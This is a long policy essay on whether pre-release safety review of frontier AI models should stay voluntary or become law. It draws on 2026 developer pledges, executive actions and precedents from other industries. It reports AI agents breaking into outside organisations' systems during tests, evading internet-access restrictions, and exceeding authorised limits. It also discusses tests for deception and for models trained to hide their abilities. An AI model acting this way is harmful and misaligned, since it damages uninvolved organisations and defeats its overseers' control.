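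Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a general halt. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quotes him in November calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

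The argument has some force, since a pause at Anthropic doesn't stop other companies' models. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies now made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore the commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

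Stelling and colleagues, whose ratings predate version 3.0, had already described how this might happen. If each company measures its own risk against its competitors', one company's lower standard gives the others an excuse to lower theirs, and standards can fall across the industry without anyone choosing that result. They also found companies revising their frameworks without publishing a list of changes or reasons for them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the July index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

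The critics' case against relying on voluntary rules doesn't depend on Anthropic having been wrong. If a responsible company can't reasonably pause alone, a promise to do so will fail when a pause is most needed, and only a rule that also binds its competitors will work.

### Accidents before release

Some of the most alarming events of 2026 happened before any release, so release rules did little about them. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI says it found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Common Dreams also lists Meta among the developers whose models got past the limits set for them.

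The incidents also show how much the public depends on developers to report their own failures. Hugging Face could give its own account, but Anthropic's account came about three months after the earliest of its incidents. Outsiders cannot know whether other companies had similar accidents and did not disclose them.

Both companies published embarrassing details, and METR published an independent investigation of the OpenAI case. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point to this openness, which is better than secrecy. But it is weak protection for the organisations whose systems the models entered, and those organisations had never agreed to take part in a test.

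### Pauses and delays

Developers have also slowed down when no law required it. In September, OpenAI announced a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, which was wider than the training pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack. The Press Trust of India attributed the September pause to an agent that had got around restrictions on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer.

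In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence for self-regulation, because the company held back a product that was nearly ready for sale on the basis of its own tests.

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI announced the pauses and that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't go on sale as planned. But only OpenAI knows whether all the relevant training stopped, which work it exempted and how badly the model did in the tests. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models on 19 November, less than eight weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time, but without the test results for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't compare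 the two versions to check.

Anthropic's delay to its next model came at an earlier stage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei announced it on 30 November, in the second part of an essay on slowing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which says the delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is "at least six weeks". Amodei called this very substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

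Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead. The company's existing business carried on, and it released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but a big index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

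The same post also gives the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors about it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Although the delay was voluntary, the law required the prospectus to be accurate, and a false statement in it would have carried legal risk.

Amodei described a second restriction, which is even harder to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that would make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Much research could fit either category, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

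Rost uses a three-part test of accountability that fits these cases well. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, and a body with authority must be able to demand the company's reasons and impose consequences. In all of these delays, outsiders saw part of what happened, but no AI regulator could demand the missing evidence or punish a company for ending a pause too soon. Some of this may soon change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

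A company that slows down voluntarily may still resist a law requiring it to. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, praised Amodei's essay and its outline for legislation. But he said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of the things the essay proposes, and that people should judge the company by its actions. He added that he would be glad to be proved wrong.

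### Why a careful company may still ship early

Competition can push even a well-meaning company to break its own rule. In this invented example, companies A and B each have a new model and can either wait for safety tests or ship early. Each number is one company's own gain.

| | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gains 8, B gains 8 | A gains 3, B gains 10 |
| A ships early | A gains 10, B gains 3 | A gains 5, B gains 5 |

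If developer B waits, developer A gains 10 by shipping early and 8 by waiting. If B ships early, A gains 5 by doing the same and 3 by waiting. Shipping early is therefore worth 2 more to A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ship early and gain 5 each, although each would have gained 8 if both had waited.

A promise to wait doesn't change either company's payoffs, so each is still tempted to break it. Each could make its promise conditional on the other waiting, but it would then need to know in time whether the other was doing so. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one competitor would always refuse.

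A penalty cancels the gain from shipping early if its expected cost, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 2. If a regulator catches one early shipper in four, the fine must be more than 8. A fine of 9 has an expected cost of 2.25. A company that ships early alone then expects 7.75, less than the 8 it would get by waiting. If both ship early, each expects 2.75, less than the 3 it could get by waiting instead.

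Better inspection allows smaller fines. If the regulator caught half of the developers that ship early, any fine above 4 would be enough. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine under California's SB 53 as $1 million per violation. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $250,000, which is very little compared with what a few weeks' lead could be worth to a company selling a frontier model.

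The example leaves out several things that might make companies more careful, including reputation. A company that ships carelessly may lose customers and staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei on how this works in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice to please their new employer. If a company's losses in staff and sales from carelessness exceeded 2, it would wait even without a fine.

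Legal liability could have the same effect, because a company that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has to subtract the payment from its gains. This works only if the victims can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay, which is doubtful for the largest catastrophes. The table also leaves out the public's losses, and a competitor in another country might not have to pay the fine.

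Companies also face the same competitors with each new model. Suppose A and B both wait until one of them cheats by shipping early, and then both ship early in every later round. The cheater gains 2 once but loses 3 in each later round, because it gets 5 instead of 8. Waiting is at least as good as cheating if each company values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. If the weight on the next round is w, the later losses add up to 3w/(1 − w), which equals 2 when w is 0.4.

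That condition is fairly easy to meet for companies that expect to compete for years. It is harder to meet if they think whoever gets ahead now will stay ahead, because later rounds of competition may then not matter. Each company must also be able to notice when the other cheats. Everybody can see an early public release, but a competitor may never learn that a company skipped its tests and used a new model internally for months.

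## Starting with voluntary review and making it compulsory later

Two AI companies would find it easier to wait for safety tests if each could see that the other was waiting too. An outside body that examined every new frontier model could show them this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body for the United States on 14 July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted it running within months, ideally before the end of the year.

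### The Hassabis proposal

The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under federal oversight. AI companies would probably pay for most of it, since it would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests that matter for national security.

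Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The model's developer would be a Frontier Lab, whatever country the developer came from and whether or not it published the weights. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

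Test results probably indicate how dangerous a model is better than training compute does, and the body could raise its thresholds without a new law. But a developer wouldn't know for certain whether the rules covered a model until after building and testing it.

In the first phase, frontier labs would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. They could also check models that carry out tasks on their own for deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. They would check for good practices too, such as watermarking AI-made images and producing reasoning that people can read. The labs would help write the first tests. Later, the testing body would write its own and keep them from the labs so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps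 every three months and drop any that had become too easy.

In the second phase, a frontier model would have to pass review before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Labs would also work with the reviewing body on serious flaws found after release. If the danger became great enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The proposal is short and leaves major gaps. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could take part by handing over its model the evening before launch. Hassabis doesn't say what the body could do about a model that does badly in the first phase, or what would count as a pass in the second. The compulsory rule covers deployment in the US market, so a lab could apparently keep using a failed model internally. Hassabis no longer runs a frontier developer, having stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive by 6 August, according to *Washington is keeping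 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump set up a narrower voluntary review six weeks before Hassabis published his proposal. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that this review comes before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The government would therefore be the first outsider to get access in a staged release.

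The order could have been stricter. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in May Trump backed away from an expected version over concerns about regulation. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft had set the window at 90 days.

A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop the test and the review scheme (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The test could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the test's secrecy gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow the review without public notice.

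The order also bars the government from creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", a clause quoted in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back AI Executive Order Setting 30-Day Voluntary Safety Review*. Agencies therefore can't use the order to turn the review into a licence, but Congress still could, because a president's order doesn't bind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

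On 4 August, three days after the 60-day deadline, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the finished framework at the White House. The administration decided not to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but one of these people told Nolan that it defines neither condition clearly. Officials want models that are close to launch-ready, and people from several parts of the administration will review them. During the review, the developer's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. This goes further than Hassabis does, because it would slow internal use as well as release.

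The framework appears to exempt open-weight models, even the releases that worry Washington most, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some makers of open models also dislike the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed another voluntary text. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the one-page document's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some news reports use only the first half of that title, and others only the second. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

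The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't break into other systems,
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems,
- have an independent outsider assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and
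- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord mainly covers how a company supervises itself, and none of its four layers calls for a review before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company with weak controls that worked as designed could therefore get a clean report. The accord also set no date for the audits, and the SI Force's 31 December deadline came later.

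| | Hassabis's standards body | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any above the benchmark thresholds, open or closed | Closed models that pose a national security risk, according to press reports | Frontier models of the six signatories |
| Examiner | A new body funded mostly by industry | Federal officials | An outside auditor working with the company |
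| Timing | Up to 30 days before release | Up to 30 days before release | Not fixed |
| Result of a bad review | Not stated at first; later, no US release | Not public | The company should fix the problem |
| Route to a legal duty | Once the tests are "effective and robust" | None, and no licensing under the order | Possible "over time" |

### Testing the case for a voluntary start

The case for beginning with voluntary review has four steps:

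1. Tests for dangerous abilities are still immature.
2. A law passed now would freeze them in that state.
3. A voluntary trial would improve the tests and earn people's trust.
4. Once the tests work, the law will make them compulsory.

Congress could require every frontier developer to submit its models for testing now, and require them to pass later. The tests are still immature, as OpenAI's difficulties in measuring Astra showed. That is a reason to delay requiring developers to pass, but not much of a reason to let them withhold their models from the testers. Compulsory submission would let the testers learn from all the models, including those that a company would rather not show them.

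If legislators write the tests into the statute itself, there is a real danger that the tests will be hard to update. Hassabis's second phase avoids this because the law would require passing the tests, while the standards body would keep updating them. Such a law needs some protection against misuse, since the power to change tests quickly can also be used to weaken them.

Whether a trial improves the tests depends on who takes part. The testers may get most of their practice on the easier cases, because careful companies have the least to fear from submitting their models and careless ones can stay away. Trust in the trial also depends on who can see the results. In criticizing the August framework, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what it contains.

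Earlier promises also give some reason for doubt. In an open letter to Hassabis, PauseAI UK (2025) and its co-signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the transparency it had promised. The complaint was about disclosure and doesn't show that the company skipped its tests, but outsiders couldn't easily check whether it had. They would have the same problem with a voluntary trial whose results were private.

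Making review compulsory is the weakest step. In 2023 the Biden administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation alongside the companies' promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. More than three years later, AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled, as *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports. Voluntary practice sometimes becomes law, as it did with California's SB 53, but that law doesn't require anyone to pass a test.

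A successful trial might even make a law less likely, because companies can then say that they don't need one. If the trial goes badly, they can say that the tests aren't ready for a law.

### The case for legislating now

Anthropic used to favour waiting, and first supported laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and that a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks.

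In that essay, published on 10 June 2026, he argues that the time for this is over because "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He would require outside tests of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency or licensed private organisations could run the tests. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these four dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

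Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal ties fines to a company's global annual revenue and raises them for repeated violations. This would fix one weakness of California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. A hypothetical 1% fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $500 million.

By 30 November, Amodei wanted more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

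- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of its employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one.
- The law could stop training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

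The waiting period would keep people in control as each model speeds up the creation of the next. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.

The head of Anthropic argues against relying on companies' promises because the public is in danger if even one company abandons them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The same problem applies to Hassabis's first phase, since a voluntary review doesn't cover developers that refuse it. But the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October was more cautious than his essay, and would let the government block a model only if it posed an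 imminent and very large danger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Reuters reported on 9 September that the company was calling for mandatory national regulation. According to amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, its lobbyists were within a week backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that relies on licensed private assessors.

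It is harder to argue that any law must be premature when the companies that would have to obey it are asking for one. But their support doesn't show that they want a good law. Amuse, an opinion newsletter that supports national rules, warns that large companies could tolerate a system that ruins small ones. If only three organisations qualify as inspectors and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage has much the same effect as a ban. The company heads also disagree about what kind of institution to create. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Amodei's federal agency, which could block models from the first day, with Hassabis's industry-funded body and the US-led international forum that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers.

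Some critics think this approach is too weak. Zvi notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a law that only requires tests would change little unless somebody can act on the results. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If Casar and Sanders are right, even a well-run review would be the wrong policy, because it could eventually allow the release of such a model.

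### The case against compulsion

The Trump administration's main objection is competition with China. Before signing the June order, Trump said that the United States was ahead and he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message of the September summit as press ahead, sound optimistic and police yourselves. The White House's (2026) proposed national policy framework would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in the AGORA database.

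How far a review would set American companies back depends on how long it takes and which developers it binds. If every developer selling in the United States had to wait 30 days, none of them would fall behind another. They could lose up to 30 days to a Chinese developer that sells elsewhere, and more if the reviewers were slow. Amodei proposes blocking China's access to advanced chips to keep it further behind, which would give American companies time to be careful. That may work, but it makes the safety law depend on a second policy that is also hard to enforce.

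The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the voluntary route. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Private standards can change faster than statutes, and companies can refuse to adopt a bad one, though they can refuse a good one too.

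Adam Thierer of R Street, another free-market think tank, has a different complaint. He told Nolan that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. A company may feel unable to refuse a voluntary review if the government is also its customer or can make trouble for it in other ways. The company then bears much of the burden of a licence without published criteria or a clear right of appeal. People who dislike regulation therefore have some reason to prefer a narrow law to an informal system that officials can change at will.

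Compulsory review also needs enough political support to become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. He might find it easier to accept a law that keeps review voluntary at first, although opponents would notice that it leads to compulsory review.

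### What should start the compulsory phase

Hassabis says that a legal duty could quickly follow once the tests have been shown to be "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would judge this. If the standards body decides, the companies that fund it have an interest in the answer. A president who opposes regulation could delay the decision indefinitely if it were left to the administration. Congress can't safely give the job to its own watchdog, the Comptroller General. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let that official determine automatic budget cuts, because this was executive work and Congress can remove him.

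It would be better to agree in advance on the conditions for making review compulsory. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend this approach for automated AI research. The government would specify thresholds for severe risk now and act only if a model crossed one. They recommend this even though they aren't sure that slowing AI is worthwhile. Part of the appeal is that people can agree on a condition while disagreeing about whether it will ever be met.

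**A fixed date** is the simplest condition, because nobody has to judge whether it has been met. However, companies could rush out models just before the date and lobby Congress to postpone it. The date might also arrive before good tests exist.

Congress could make review compulsory after a set number of completed voluntary reviews, say 20, which would at least ensure that the testers had some practice. Companies could stall by submitting nothing, or reach the total with minor updates that teach the testers very little. Congress could rule out minor updates by counting only new frontier models from several developers, but then a few companies could block the compulsory stage by not taking part. Completing 20 reviews also wouldn't guarantee that any of them were done well.

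**A measured level of reliability** comes closest to what Hassabis means, but it is hard to establish. Suppose Congress wants 95% confidence that the tests catch at least 90% of dangerous models. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of catching *n* dangerous models in a row would be 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 29. The testers would therefore need to catch 29 dangerous models in a row, or 45 out of 46 if they missed one. If the industry produces four dangerous models a year, as in the earlier invented example, reaching 29 would take more than seven years. The testers also can't be sure which of the models they cleared were dangerous.

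They could get around this by creating their own test cases. Researchers would take models with known dangerous abilities, train some to hide those abilities, mix them with harmless models and see which ones the testers caught. This could take months instead of years, though a danger planted for the trial may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. The trial must include harmless models to show whether the tests can tell them apart from dangerous ones, since a test that failed every model would also catch every dangerous one. If the body replaces its tests every three months, it must also keep repeating the trial, or companies can argue that the results apply to tests it no longer uses.

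**A serious incident** would create political support for action, but only after somebody had been hurt. Companies could hide an incident or dispute that their model caused it. Much would also depend on the threshold. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack. A lower threshold, such as any break-in to an outside organisation's systems, would already have been met several times. Nolan also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing two models.

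Since each condition can fail in a different way, a law could use whichever comes first. The number of reviews adds little if the law already measures reliability, so this sample clause leaves it out:

A statute could make review of frontier models voluntary at first and set when it becomes compulsory for each area of risk. Developers could then release a frontier model in the United States only if it had passed review in every area where review was compulsory. Review would become compulsory in an area on the earliest of three dates. The first is 60 days after the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology certifies that a blind trial, run by people whom no developer pays, has shown with 95% confidence that the tests for that area catch at least 90% of dangerous models and clear at least 80% of harmless ones. The second is 60 days after the Secretary of Commerce finds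 that a frontier model contributed, in that area, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the Secretary has not ruled on a credible report of such an incident within 90 days, the finding would count as made. The third is 1 July 2028, which no official could postpone.

The clause works area by area because the tests won't all mature together. Hacking tests can be checked against real software flaws, but nobody has an equally good way to check tests of whether a model would escape its developer's control. A hostile administration could refuse to certify any of the tests, but this would delay the duty only until July 2028. Congress could still change the date, but only by a public vote. A legislature that wanted more evidence in the meantime could make submission compulsory from the start and postpone only the duty to pass.

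Setting a fixed date risks making review compulsory while some tests are still poor. Developers would then lose time on harmless models that failed, and some dangerous models would pass. But a fixed date also gives developers that dislike regulation a good reason to help make the tests accurate, because they will soon have to pass whatever tests exist. Under Hassabis's wording, the same developers gain from weak tests, because weak tests keep the review voluntary.

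## What other industries show about self-regulation that became law

Hassabis took his model from US stockbrokers, whose association was voluntary for 45 years after Congress authorised it, then became compulsory. Nuclear operators, chemical companies and online platforms have also tried to regulate themselves, with quite different results.

| | US stockbrokers | US nuclear operators | US chemical companies | Online platforms in the EU |
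|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it? | The 1929 crash and weak supervision of trading outside the exchanges | The Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | The Bhopal disaster, 1984, and falling public trust | Fear of disinformation before the 2019 European election |
| Who had to join? | Nobody at first, then nearly every firm | Nobody by law, but every operator did | Members of the main trade association | Nobody |
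| Who could punish? | The association, under a federal agency | A federal regulator and the industry's insurer | The association, which never expelled anyone in the programme's early years | Nobody at first, then the European Commission in part |
| What made it compulsory? | An act of Congress, 1983 | Insurance, not law | Association rules, not law | Signing is still voluntary, but large signatories face audits |
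| Did conduct improve? | Unclear | Yes, though the cause is uncertain | Apparently not on pollution, probably on accidents | Unknown |

### Stockbrokers

After the 1929 crash, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets. Thousands of small firms traded outside the stock exchanges, far more than the SEC could watch. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these firms form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered as one the next year. William O. Douglas, who headed the SEC when the act passed, compared the government's role in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

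Securities firms could refuse to join the National Association of Securities Dealers, but members gave trade discounts only to each other and charged outsiders the same prices as the public. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's account of the legal disputes that followed. In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which investigates and prosecutes its members and judges the cases itself.

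This is the closest precedent for Hassabis's plan, but the SEC existed before the association did, and Congress has not created an agency with that role for frontier AI. The brokers also had a commercial reason to volunteer. A government could give AI developers one too, for example by buying only from companies that submit their models for review, though critics would reasonably question how voluntary that review was.

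It is hard to say whether the association made brokers more honest, because there have been almost no outsiders to compare them with since 1983. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Compulsory membership doesn't keep every bad broker out, but the researchers could count the offenders because FINRA publishes their records.

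### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator had reason to care how safely the worst operator ran its plants, because another accident anywhere might have closed all of them.

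INPO sends teams that include engineers from rival operators to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives see each other's grades, so a bad one is embarrassing. It can also be expensive, because the industry's insurer, which requires INPO membership, considers the grades when it sets premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a plant itself, but it twice gave its assessments to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

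Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Industry figures are consistent with his judgment. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, the plants' output rose from 56% to 88% of the maximum.

Plants clearly ran better, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators earned more from plants that ran without interruption. King and Lenox add that government regulation had reduced competition among operators, which made it easier for them to help each other. AI developers have no such protection from competition.

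### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

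The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and required every member to follow it. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets. Its pollution section called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

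AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same design as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, since each developer sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. The program's results therefore deserve close attention.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which US factories must report their emissions of dangerous chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect for its size and line of business. They then compared members' progress with non-members'.

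Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the code.

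Their explanation is that a code without penalties works as a "smoke screen". If clean and dirty companies sign the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and the dirty ones gain the most from signing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, also lists free riding among the problems, because the whole industry suffers when one company's effort falls short. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such weaknesses in the programme.

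Two later studies of the programme had mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers estimated that membership cut the number of accidents by about 69%. One plausible reason is that explosions are expensive for the company and conspicuous, while neighbours may not notice slightly dirtier air. AI developers may likewise work hardest to prevent the failures that would be most expensive or embarrassing for them.

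King and Lenox measured the programme in its early form. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox presented a follow-up that year, a representative of the programme replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the move to compulsory compliance and audits remarkable for a scheme that may have begun as a way to prevent regulation.

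In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise. He now thinks effective schemes need outside pressure, usually from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on whether members comply.

Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because the law already required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had signed the code. AI has no equivalent register, so a voluntary scheme could do equally badly for years before outsiders could prove it.

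### The EU code on disinformation

In 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms to agree on a code against disinformation before the following year's European Parliament election, and said it might legislate if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that October. They chose their own commitments and reported their own progress. The Commission's review in 2020 found that signatories had applied the code unevenly and had no common way to measure results. A stronger version followed in 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments, but Twitter, now X, left the following year.

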